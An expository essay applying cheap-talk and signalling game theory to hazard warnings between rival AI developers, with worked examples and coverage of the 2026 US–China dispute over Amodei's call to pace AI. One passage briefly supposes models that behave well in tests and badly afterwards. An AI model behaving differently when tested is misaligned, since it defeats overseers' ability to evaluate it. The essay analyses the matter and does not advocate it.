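# Hazard warnings used to persuade a rival to slow its AI program

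## What these warnings are and why a rival may doubt them

In a hazard warning, one party tells a rival that a technology is dangerous to both of them, hoping to change what the rival does. Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence now give each other such warnings, usually with a request to slow down or take more precautions. Often the party giving the warning would also gain if the rival complied, which gives it a reason to overstate the danger and gives the rival a reason to doubt the warning even when the danger is real.

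In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to improve their models more slowly. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Two days after Amodei's call, a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry for comment. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*.

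### The terms

Economists have studied this kind of talk for decades and supplied most of the vocabulary for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a sender who knows more than the receiver and reports to it. The receiver then takes an action that determines how both of them fare. With hazard warnings, the sender is the party giving the warning and the receiver is the rival that has to decide how to respond.

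*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A public essay about what a company has seen in its unreleased models comes close to that. By contrast, a receiver can test verifiable evidence without trusting the sender, for instance by repeating the sender's experiment on its own machines.

Bias is how much more caution the sender wants from the receiver than the receiver would choose if it knew the facts. The game theory lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a standard model of this. Let θ be the true severity of the danger, a the amount of caution the receiver takes, and b the bias. The receiver's payoff is −(θ − a)² and the sender's is −(θ + b − a)². The receiver does best when its caution matches the danger, at a = θ, while the sender prefers a = θ + b. So if the danger deserves 3 units of caution and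 the bias is 2, the sender wants the receiver to take 5.

The sender in this formula does care about the truth, since it wants more caution when the danger is worse. The receiver does too, so talk between them can carry some information, though Sobel and Crawford found that the sender is deliberately vague.

### Where the motive to exaggerate comes from

A sender has a motive to exaggerate a danger, and some hope of getting away with it, when the two sides compete, both face the danger, the receiver cannot check the claim, and heeding the warning burdens the receiver more than the sender.

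An invented case shows what each of these does. Two AI companies, Alder and Birch, sell to the same customers. Alder tells Birch that a certain training method produces models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and that one such model loose on the internet would do enormous damage to everybody, including Alder and Birch. The evidence comes from an Alder model that nobody outside the company has seen. Alder has already switched to another method, while Birch is halfway through a long training run with the old one.

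Suppose the fault would harm only Birch, by ruining its product. A competitor would welcome that and have no honest reason to mention it, so Birch should suspect sabotage. For the extreme case, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the MIT OpenCourseWare notes show that the receiver does no better by listening than by hearing babble. The shared danger therefore gives Birch a reason to listen. It isn't what tempts Alder to exaggerate, though exaggerating would be useless if Birch didn't listen.

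If the danger is real but the companies sell in unrelated markets, Alder gains nothing when Birch falls behind, so it loses most of its reason to exaggerate the danger. It still has some reason to exaggerate, because an accident at Birch would hurt Alder and Alder pays nothing for Birch's precautions. Alder therefore wants Birch to take more precautions than Alder would take at its own expense.

If Alder instead gives Birch the test to run on Birch's own half-trained model, Alder's motives matter much less. Alder still benefits from a true result, and it may be withholding another test that found no hazard, but it can't fabricate the result Birch gets. Amodei's essay takes a step in this direction by committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. A Chinese rival might still not trust evaluators admitted by an American company.

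Suppose, finally, that Alder is halfway through the same kind of training run, so that its own advice would hurt it as much as Birch, and that it stops first. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an act that would hurt the sender too much to be worth doing if its warning were false. Receivers do ask for something like this. On 30 August 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account with ties to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, demanded proof that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks with China, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

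### Four warnings that look alike

Birch receives a letter in which a competitor asks it to stop. At least four different stories could lie behind that letter.

| What happened at Alder | Does the sender gain? | Does the sender claim more than it believes? | Is the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests found the fault, and Alder reports them straight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tests hinted at a fault, and Alder presents it as certain | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
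| Bad tests showed a fault that isn't there, and Alder believed them | Yes | No | No |
| A researcher warned in good faith, and Alder's lobbyists repeat the warning to hurt Birch | The lobbyists do | The researcher does not, the lobbyists may | Perhaps |

In every row somebody gains if Birch obeys, so all four warnings are self-serving, whether or not they are true. Only one has to be an exaggerated warning, meaning one whose sender claims more danger than it believes there is. If Alder privately puts the chance of disaster at 10% and writes 50%, it has exaggerated, even if the real chance turns out to be 60%. Nobody lied in the warning based on bad tests, but it will still end as a false alarm, meaning a warning after which the announced danger doesn't occur.

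The lobbyists' version is probably the hardest to judge from abroad, because people with different motives look to the receiver like a single campaign. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes such a mixture in American AI policy. Many of those who worry about AI are sincere, and she traces their sincerity to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. Washington politicians, meanwhile, see the technology as a chance to realise their own ideological ambitions. A Chinese reader who notices those ambitions may well conclude that the worry is a pretext for them.

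### Why a motive does not make a warning false

Houses do burn down, but a seller of smoke alarms has a motive to say so and would probably say it even if it were false. That is a good reason to look for fire statistics elsewhere, though the seller's motive doesn't affect how often houses burn down.

Some arithmetic shows how far the doubt should go. Say Birch starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Alder's danger is real.

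- A disinterested expert, who would give the warning in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and in 10% of those where it isn't, raises Birch's estimate to about 69%.
- A competitor who would give it in 95% of the real cases and 60% of the unreal ones raises the estimate to about 28%.
- A competitor who would give the warning whatever the facts leaves it at 20%.

This is called discounting, which means giving a warning less weight because of the sender's motive or record. It is reasonable, but at most it returns Birch to the estimate of the danger it had before the letter came. To go lower and conclude from Alder's greed that the training method is safe, Birch would have to think Alder is more likely to warn about safe methods than about dangerous ones.

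Economic research supports discounting a biased adviser's warnings, but only to a point. According to the entry *Cheap Talk* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, information becomes noisier as the adviser becomes more biased, and a receiver can do better by consulting additional experts. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in an article also titled *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that communication generally leads to efficient results.

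People can judge whether a warning is true separately from the motive behind it when they try. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and treated the sincerity of Amodei's concern as a separate matter. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing do this less well. They use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do. She doesn't consider this method wrong, but she finds that the analysts often miss wholehearted conviction where it exists.

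The Chinese officials who dismissed the American call did not deny that AI is dangerous, either. Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) that China's minister of state security had set out six principal risks from AI that same weekend. On 15 September, the day after the remark about fear-mongering, Guo told Bloomberg that China took AI's risks seriously and wanted prompt safeguards to keep the technology under control (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*).

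### Leaders, followers and what they ask for

Both the leader and the follower in an AI race have something to gain from a slowdown. The leader wants to keep its lead and the follower wants time to catch up, and which of them succeeds depends on the form of the slowdown.

Suppose Alder is at 100 on a scale of AI capability and Birch is at 80, and each gains 20 points a year. If only Birch pauses for a year, the gap doubles to 40. If only Alder pauses, Birch catches up. A one-year cap at 100 has the same effect, although on paper it binds both companies equally. If both work at half speed, the gap stays at 20 points, but Birch needs two years instead of one to reach Alder's current level. So a leader has reason to favour equal slowing, a follower has reason to favour a cap, and each can describe its preferred option as neutral.

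This is partly why one proposal can attract opposite suspicions. Amodei argued in an essay that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without costing the United States its lead. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the essay as a veiled call to "contain" China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued instead that the plan would help China. Whether it would depends largely on who slowed down. If only American companies did, China would gain ground, but if American chip controls held Chinese developers back at the same time, China might well lose ground.

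A sender may ask its rival to stop work or to add costly safeguards while work continues, and the rival needs to believe much more of the warning to agree to stop. Suppose an accident would cost Birch 1,000 in some currency, stopping for a year would cost 100, and extra testing would cost 5. Stopping is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than ten percentage points, while testing needs to lower it by only half a point. A sender who wants Birch to stop therefore has to claim a greater danger and is more tempted to exaggerate. Even a warning that Birch discounts heavily might be enough to justify the testing.

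A request for safeguards can still be self-serving. A company that has already built a safeguard loses nothing by demanding it of everyone else, and a large company can spread the cost over more sales than a small one. Safeguards are also harder for outsiders to check than a halt in training. A big training run uses many chips, so an inspector with access to the data centre has some chance of noticing whether it has stopped, whereas a rival can promise careful testing and then do it carelessly. Amodei's request falls somewhere between a halt and safeguards. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training", and asked companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

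### What different kinds of evidence can settle

It takes different evidence to show whether the sender gains from a warning, whether it exaggerates, and whether the danger is real. The gain is usually the easiest to establish because market positions, share offerings and policy demands are largely public. A sender exaggerates when it describes the danger as greater than it believes it to be, and outsiders can seldom learn what it believes except from internal documents or conduct that contradicts its warnings. Only technical work on AI systems can show whether the danger is real.

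A theorist can use formal models to work out what follows if a sender has a given bias and the receiver knows it, but not to measure how large Anthropic's or Beijing's bias is. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the truth and sets the payoffs, and so can tell a lie from a mistake, which is almost never possible in politics. Blume, Lai and Lim survey many such experiments on cheap talk, focusing on those firmly grounded in theory. But the participants are usually individuals playing for modest sums, while a government weighing a rival's warning has ministries, intelligence services and much more to lose.

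Field studies of false alarms, such as those on storm warnings, involve real consequences, but they are less useful here because weather forecasters don't compete with the people they warn. Earlier international disputes did involve rivals, and historians can sometimes tell in hindsight whether the danger was real. However, there are few such cases, and nobody can rerun them without the warning. The statements of 2025 and 2026 are the most relevant evidence, but also the hardest to interpret. They show what people said and asked for, but a speech about a foreign rival often has a domestic audience too, and a spokesperson's scorn for a warning is poor evidence of what the government privately thinks of it.

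## Theory: how much an unprovable warning can tell a rival

If a competitor would warn Birch of a danger whether or not it existed, the warning wouldn't change Birch's estimate of the danger. To find out when a competitor would behave this way, game theorists work out what the sender gains from each message and how a receiver who knows this would respond. They then look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would want to change its strategy if the other side's stayed the same.

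### A warning that changes nothing

Alder knows whether the fault in Birch's training method is severe or mild, but Birch knows only that the chance of a severe fault is 0.2. If Birch pauses, it gains 6 when the fault is severe, because it avoids an accident, and loses 4 when the fault is mild, because it has wasted time. If Birch puts the chance of a severe fault at q, its expected gain from pausing is 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. So Birch pauses only if q is at least 0.4. At 0.2 it expects to lose 2 by pausing, so it continues.

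Alder gains 3 if Birch pauses, whether or not the fault is severe, because it picks up customers in the meantime. If Birch acted on warnings, Alder would send one every time. Birch can work this out, so it ignores them and misses a gain of 6 in the one case in five where the fault is severe, an average loss of 1.2.

Alder loses too. If it told the truth and Birch believed it, Birch would pause in a fifth of cases and Alder would earn 0.6 on average instead of nothing. Alder would therefore be better off if it were unable to lie, but promising honesty wouldn't convince Birch, because Alder could make the same promise just as easily if it planned to lie.

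Birch could tolerate a fair amount of lying. If Alder reported every severe fault and also reported 37.5% of the mild ones as severe, a warning would raise Birch's estimate of the probability that the fault is severe to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375) = 0.4, just enough for a pause. But once Birch believes the warnings, Alder has no reason to stop at 37.5%.

Sharing the danger doesn't make Alder's warning more credible. Suppose an accident at Birch would also reduce Alder's payoff by 6. A pause at Birch is then worth 9 to Alder if the fault is severe and 3 if it is mild. Alder wants the pause in both cases, so it warns in both. Its warning can inform Birch only if Alder would sometimes prefer that Birch continue.

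Farrell and Rabin make the same point with a job applicant. If she would be miserable in a demanding job she couldn't do well, the employer can ask how able she is and trust her answer. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer. They call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. If Birch had been Alder's biggest customer, and a needless pause had cost Alder more in lost orders than it gained, "the fault is severe" would have been self-signalling and a plain letter would have been enough.

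### A sender that wants only somewhat more caution

In that example, Birch had only two options, and Alder always wanted Birch to choose the same one. Sobel and Crawford studied a sender who wants the receiver to be more cautious only up to a point, and such a sender can convey some information.

With the payoffs given earlier, Birch wants caution equal to the danger θ and Alder wants θ + b. In the usual textbook version, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and both sides know b, but only Alder knows θ. Birch does best to set its caution at the average of the dangers that are still possible after it hears Alder's message.

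Birch can't rely on exact reports, because Alder would exaggerate them. With a bias of 0.1 and a danger of 0.5, Alder would report 0.6 if Birch believed its numbers. If Birch learned to subtract 0.1, Alder would report 0.7, and so on. Broader messages can still be credible because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message need not be precise to be meaningful. If Birch recognises only a few broad messages, the smallest exaggeration open to Alder may be bigger than Alder wants.

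Suppose Alder can send two messages, "low" for dangers below some threshold t and "high" for dangers above it. Birch responds to each with a level of caution equal to the midpoint of its range, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". Alder will use the messages honestly only if it is indifferent between them when the danger is exactly t. Its ideal level of caution at that point, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between Birch's two responses. A 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare solves this and gets t = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias of b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and Birch's caution is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

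If Alder sees a danger of 0.25, it wants Birch's caution to be 0.35. Saying "low" would produce 0.20 too little caution and saying "high" would produce 0.30 too much, so Alder truthfully says "low". If the danger is 0.35, Alder wants caution of 0.45 and says "high", because the result is closer to what it wants. It also says "high" when the danger is 0.95, and it can't credibly add that the danger is much worse this time. Birch is therefore far too cautious when the danger is 0.35 and not nearly cautious enough when it is 0.95.

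More messages are possible only if the bias is smaller. Suppose two neighbouring ranges were equally long and the true danger lay on the boundary between them. The true danger would be equally far from both midpoints, so Alder's bias would lead it to choose the higher range. To prevent this, the upper range must extend far enough that its midpoint is too high to attract Alder. The lecture's calculations show that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. For N messages, the condition is 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

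The table shows the best result that messages can achieve at several levels of bias. Not knowing the danger causes Birch an expected loss, and the last column shows how much of that loss the messages remove.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Dangers covered by the gravest message | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 63% |
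| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

The most serious warning is always the least precise. At a bias of 0.2, Birch learns almost nothing from "high" but learns from "low" that the danger is below 0.1. A receiver can therefore learn more from an alarmist's reassurance than from its alarms, which people who dismiss a biased sender altogether tend to miss.

Alder doesn't profit from its bias either. Birch allows for the bias, so Birch's average caution is 0.5 in every row of the table, the same as the average danger. The bias only makes Birch's caution match the danger less closely, which hurts both of them. Both are best off with as many messages as the bias permits.

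Nothing guarantees that they will get there. If Birch ignores every message, Alder has no reason to write one thing rather than another, so its messages carry no information and Birch is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie to each other. They argue that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to think that. The outcome is easier to imagine between two governments that have distrusted each other for decades.

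Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and replaced it, but the theorem still holds. Its assumptions are more open to question. The model assumes that the sender knows the danger exactly and speaks once, that everyone knows the sender's bias, and that only the receiver acts.

Other economists have relaxed these assumptions, and *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews several of their results. Uncertainty about the sender's bias can help a little. If the receiver thinks the sender may be unbiased, an unbiased sender can report low dangers exactly. Several rounds of talk can usually convey more information than one. If the scale of danger has no upper limit, and either lying itself harms the sender or some receivers are gullible, the sender can even reveal everything. The sender then exaggerates,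 and a sophisticated receiver knows how to correct for it.

An unreliable channel can also help a sender communicate honestly. Blume and colleagues retell an example in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two situations. When no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. The receiver therefore reacts less strongly to silence, and the sender can be honest without hurting its own interests.

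It is harder to say what b would be for an AI developer writing to a rival. The model applies only if the sender would, at some point, find the receiver too careful. A government that mainly fears an accident abroad may meet this condition, since it has no wish to harm its neighbour's economy. So may a company that fears a panic would bring heavy regulation on the whole industry. But a company competing for the same customers may welcome every extra month its rival loses, which would put it in the same position as Alder in the two-option example, no matter how real the danger is.

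### Promises to hold back as well

A hazard warning often comes with an offer to slow down if the rival does too. The rival then has to judge both what the sender knows about the danger and what the sender intends to do. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason to think that such offers give no information about the sender's intentions.

His example is a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it. The table below shows the game with AI developers in place of the hunters and the payoffs Farrell and Rabin use. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

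| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Alder races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Birch holds back, Alder earns 9 by holding back too and 8 by racing. So if Alder promises restraint and thinks that Birch believes it, Alder does best to keep the promise. Farrell and Rabin call such a promise self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because an Alder that secretly plans to race would make the same promise, since it earns 8 if Birch holds back and 7 if Birch races. Birch should hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that Alder will, and the promise gives it no grounds for being surer than before. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

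The argument assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, that they play only once, and that breaking a promise carries no penalty. Most importantly, it assumes that each side is better off if the other holds back, whether or not it holds back itself. Unfortunately, that last assumption fits AI competition well.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, strengthen the argument by adding uncertainty about the sender. In their example, two firms decide whether to adopt a new technology. It returns 100 to each firm if both adopt it and nothing otherwise. Adoption costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. If the firms cannot talk, the second firm can expect at best 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from adopting, so neither adopts.

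Suppose the first firm can now announce its cost. If the second firm's adoption also harms the first firm by 1, the announcement is believable, and the two adopt together whenever the cost is low. If it instead benefits the first firm by 1, the announcement is useless, because a high-cost firm would claim to be low-cost to get that benefit. So a change that makes joint adoption better for the sender can make it impossible to arrange. Baliga and Morris prove that the sender's message conveys no information whenever the receiver has two actions and every kind of sender wants it to take the same one. They also found that a receiver with more than two actions may learn something, but that such communication is very fragile.

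People do not always behave as Aumann's logic requires. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play several versions of the stag hunt, including one with the payoffs above multiplied by ten. When one player could first send a written statement of intent, both players cooperated in 77 of 90 rounds (86%), compared with 17% of rounds without messages. Messages increased cooperation far less when senders had to choose their move before writing, as Farrell had suspected. A sender who promises to cooperate before deciding can still be swayed by the promise, whereas one who has already decided to race knows it is a lie.

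*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports results closer to Aumann's view. When players could talk, they announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, up from 19% when they couldn't talk. Charness's finding about the order of events is probably the most useful for a receiver of hazard warnings. An offer of restraint deserves more weight if the sender makes it before settling its plans than if it has already bought the chips and started the training run.

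### How talk can still prevent a race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) replied to Aumann without assuming that any player is gullible or honest. In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and the two costs are drawn independently. At nearly any cost it might draw, a country would most like neither side to build, but would build if it expected the other to. If its cost is low enough, it builds whatever it expects the other to do.

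A few countries that would always build weapons can push all the others into building too. Suppose the cost of building is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across countries, building alone brings a gain of 0.05 before costs, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 1.5. The 5% of countries with costs below 0.05 always build. A 5% chance of facing one of them makes every country with a cost below about 0.12 build for safety. That raises the risk to 12%, so every country with a cost below 0.23 builds too. The threshold then rises to 0.38, 0.60 and 0.92, until every country builds. An arms race is certain, though 95% of countries would have preferred peace.

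Baliga and Sjöström then let both sides send a message before choosing whether to build, and found an equilibrium with two messages, "dove" and "hawk". The most aggressive countries say "dove" because they want to catch the other side unarmed. Countries with high costs also say "dove", but sincerely. Those in between say "hawk" because they most want to match the other side's choice, and saying "hawk" lets them predict it. If both say "hawk", both hold back, since neither is the type that always builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", each trusts the other, and sometimes one holds back while the other builds.

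This works because the hawks identify themselves. Their presence among the doves helped spread the fear that leads countries to build, and without them a peaceful dove faces a small enough risk to hold back. With the numbers above, the hawks are the countries with costs between 0.125 and 0.375. Both sides then hold back 45% of the time, both build 39% of the time, and in the remaining 16% an aggressive country builds while a trusting one holds back. If only one country in a thousand always builds, and the gain from building alone is correspondingly small, both hold back about 88% of the time. Without talk, both hold back 0% of the time in either case.

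The paper offers historical parallels for these roles. Before the First World War, Britain sincerely proposed a pause in building battleships, while Germany was hawkish. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's, without intending to keep to the limit. A receiver can't tell sincere doves from insincere ones by what they say, so its trust has to depend on how rare it thinks the insincere ones are.

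This only partly answers Aumann. The result holds only if countries that always build are rare, and Baliga and Sjöström say that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to race whatever the other does. A developer is in that position if it expects the first company past some level of capability to win the whole market, and so is a government that expects lasting military dominance. The two sides also learn only about each other's motives, not about how dangerous the weapons are. The model therefore gives at most a reason to take a rival's offer of mutual restraint seriously, and no reason to believe the rival's account of the hazard.

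Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, also concluded that statements that require no sacrifice to make can change adversaries' beliefs about each other's intentions. In his model, a threatened state has options besides standing firm or backing down.

### Warnings that cost the sender something

If Alder's words can't persuade Birch, giving something up may. In the two-option example, suppose a warning also commits Alder to pause, and Alder loses k by pausing. As before, Alder would lose 6 from an accident at Birch, which a pause by Birch would prevent, and Alder gains 3 in business whenever Birch pauses.

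| | Fault is severe | Fault is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's gain in business | 3 | 3 |
| Harm that Alder avoids | 6 | 0 |
| Cost of Alder's own pause | −k | −k |
| Total for Alder if it warns and Birch obeys | 9 − k | 3 − k |

Alder warns of a severe fault if k is below 9 and keeps quiet about a mild one if k is above 3, so between 3 and 9 it warns only when the fault is severe. Birch can then believe the warning and pause, which gives it the average gain of 1.2 that it had to forgo before. The shared harm changes only how much Alder wants the pause. That didn't help when Alder gave up nothing to warn, but now it determines whether Alder will give up k to do so.

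When k is below 3, Alder would warn of mild faults too if Birch always obeyed. Birch could respond by obeying only some warnings. At k = 1.5, for instance, there is an equilibrium in which Birch obeys half of them and Alder warns falsely in 37.5% of mild cases, but Birch is then no better off than if it ignored every warning. When k is above 9, Alder stays silent even about a severe fault, so Birch would be wrong to find its silence reassuring.

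Suppose Alder's business gain from a pause at Birch is g and the harm it avoids is h. Alder's warning is believable if Alder gives up between g and g + h to send it. Fiercer competition raises g, which moves the whole range up, so a sender that stands to gain 30 has to give up more than 30. A larger shared danger raises h, which widens the range and makes it easier to find an amount that works.

Alder may be wrong. Suppose its tests detect 90% of severe faults but also wrongly flag 10% of harmless methods. After a bad result, Alder puts the chance of a severe fault at about 69%, and the believable range shrinks to between about 3.2 and 7.2. Within that range, Birch also arrives at 69%, just as it would if a disinterested expert had reported the same result from the same tests. A costly signal can remove the doubt about Alder's motive, but it can't make the tests more accurate.

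### What an AI developer could put at stake

In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner sorted the possible costs into four kinds and gave examples from AI.

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** come at the start, for instance from building large test facilities.
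- **Installment costs** continue into the future, as with lasting verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back later. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is an example.

Each of these is convincing only if it costs more than the sender would gain from a rival obeying a false warning. A company that would gain billions from a competitor's lost year does not prove its sincerity by spending a few million on a test facility. The facility may also pay for itself by improving the company's products. A promise to test is convincing only if somebody will notice when the company breaks it and penalize the company.

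Lost time is a better candidate, because the sender is asking the receiver to give up time. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discuss Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. A developer could also stop a training run that outsiders can observe, give up the revenue from a finished model, or let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. Each step would hurt the developer, and the rival could see at least part of the sacrifice.

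A rival government might still misjudge how much a pause costs a company. The CSET brief cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments and from firms in other countries. A ministry used to directing state-owned firms may not appreciate how much a missed product launch hurts a private company shortly before a share offering. It may also doubt that a company that pauses is acting independently of its government.

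Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a difficulty more particular to AI, which is how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If such AI brought overwhelming power, an aggressive state would willingly accept large losses now for later gains, and sums that look enormous today might be trivial after rapid economic growth. In the terms of the example, g becomes so large that hardly any present sacrifice exceeds it. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take over and because power may change those who hold it. Patell and Guest add that a smaller reassurance might be enough if an adversary doubts that such dominance is possible or that the United States will reach it. Similarly, a modest pause can make a warning persuasive between rivals who think they are competing for next year's sales,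 but it is much less persuasive if they think the winner will rule.

### Whether a leader's pause is too cheap

Receivers can also object that the leader in a race loses less by pausing than anyone else would. A company that is well ahead can stop for some months and still be ahead, particularly if its rival stops too. If Alder would lose only 2 by pausing and gain 3 from a false warning, Birch should not take the pause as proof that the warning is true.

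The objection is sound as far as it goes, but Birch seldom knows what a pause costs Alder. Suppose Birch thinks the cost is either 2, in which case Alder would warn regardless, or 5, in which case Alder would warn only of severe faults. Birch should still obey the warning as long as it puts the chance that the cost is 2 at 37.5% or less. This matches the amount of lying it could tolerate at the beginning, and for the same reason. Birch should therefore ignore the warning only if it thinks the lower cost is fairly likely, not merely possible.

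A pause can also hurt the leader, which may have the most revenue to lose. Other competitors that keep working during the pause will gain on it whatever Birch does. If only Alder and Birch paused in a market with five serious developers, Alder could lose its lead.

The terms of the pause matter too, since Alder keeps its lead if both companies stop but may lose it if it stops alone. An offer to stop first, or to stop for longer than Birch, is therefore much better evidence than an offer to stop together. But if Birch accepts only proof that makes Alder lose more than 9, Alder will carry on without warning Birch, even when the fault is severe.

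## Theory: how one false alarm weakens the next warning

A company that warns a rival once will probably warn it again, and the rival will remember how the first warning turned out. Game theorists treat this memory as reputation, here the receiver's belief about which kind of sender it faces. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, modelled reputation as arising from slight uncertainty about another player's payoffs. If Birch knew exactly what Alder gains from a pause, it would learn nothing more about Alder's motives from Alder's past conduct.

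### One false alarm

As before, the fault in Birch's training method is severe with probability 0.2, and Birch pauses if it puts the chance of a severe fault at 0.4 or more. Birch now thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Alder is honest. An honest Alder always warns of a severe fault and mistakenly warns in 10% of mild cases. A manipulative Alder warns every time.

Birch responds to a warning using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. A severe fault always leads to a warning, and a mild one does so with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. After a warning, Birch therefore puts the chance of a severe fault at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37), or about 0.403, and pauses.

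During the pause, Birch studies the method and finds that the fault was mild. An honest Alder would have made that mistake one time in ten, and a manipulative Alder would have sent the warning anyway. Birch's trust in Alder therefore falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.3), or about 0.19. Later Alder warns Birch about another method. The warning raises Birch's estimate of the chance that this fault is severe only to about 0.23, and Birch carries on. If Alder was honest all along, the chance is 0.71.

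| What happened the first time | Birch's trust in Alder | Belief after the next warning | Birch's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder warned and the fault was severe | 0.70 | 0.40 | Pauses |
| Alder warned and the fault was mild | 0.19 | 0.23 | Carries on |
| Alder warned and nobody learned which it was | 0.40 | 0.28 | Carries on |
| Alder said nothing | 1.00 | 0.71 | Pauses |

Alder gains no trust by being right, because a manipulative company would have sent the same warning. It gains trust only by staying silent.

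Birch obeys Alder only if its trust in Alder is at least 69%, and Alder started with barely enough. Each false alarm divides the odds that Alder is honest by ten, so Alder would have had to start with about 96% trust for Birch to obey it again after one false alarm.

The result depends more on how Birch imagines a manipulator. Suppose Birch expects a manipulative Alder to warn of every severe fault but only half of the mild ones. A false alarm then lowers Birch's trust to about 0.32, which is still just high enough for Birch to obey the next warning. Birch stops listening only after a second false alarm, so a manipulator who lies less often can tell more lies before being ignored. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, found a similar effect in finance. Inside information is often wrong, so the public can't easily tell lies from honest mistakes, and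 an insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

### Telling the truth in order to lie later

If silence earns trust, a manipulative company has a reason to stay silent for a while. Alder might not give a false warning when a pause by Birch is worth only 3, so that Birch will believe it when a pause is worth 30. Once Birch expects this, Alder's silence no longer proves that Alder is honest.

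In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied people who must decide whether to trust somebody whose motives they don't know. A person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may at some point benefit from exploiting that credibility. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) write that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend.

Salonen and Wiberg work through an example, closely based on one by Kreps and Wilson, in which a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. A more able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate shares its aims. If it hired only once, it would choose the safe candidate.

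Over five periods, the board hires the able candidate at least four times. If he secretly opposes its aims, he earns 2 in a period when he follows the board's policy, 3 when he follows his own, and 1 when he isn't hired. He follows the board's policy for the first three periods, because a betrayal would gain him 1 at once but lose him more later. In the fourth period he betrays the board half the time. If he doesn't, the board's trust rises to one half, so it is indifferent between the candidates and hires him again half the time. If hired in the last period, he follows his own policy because he has no later job to lose.

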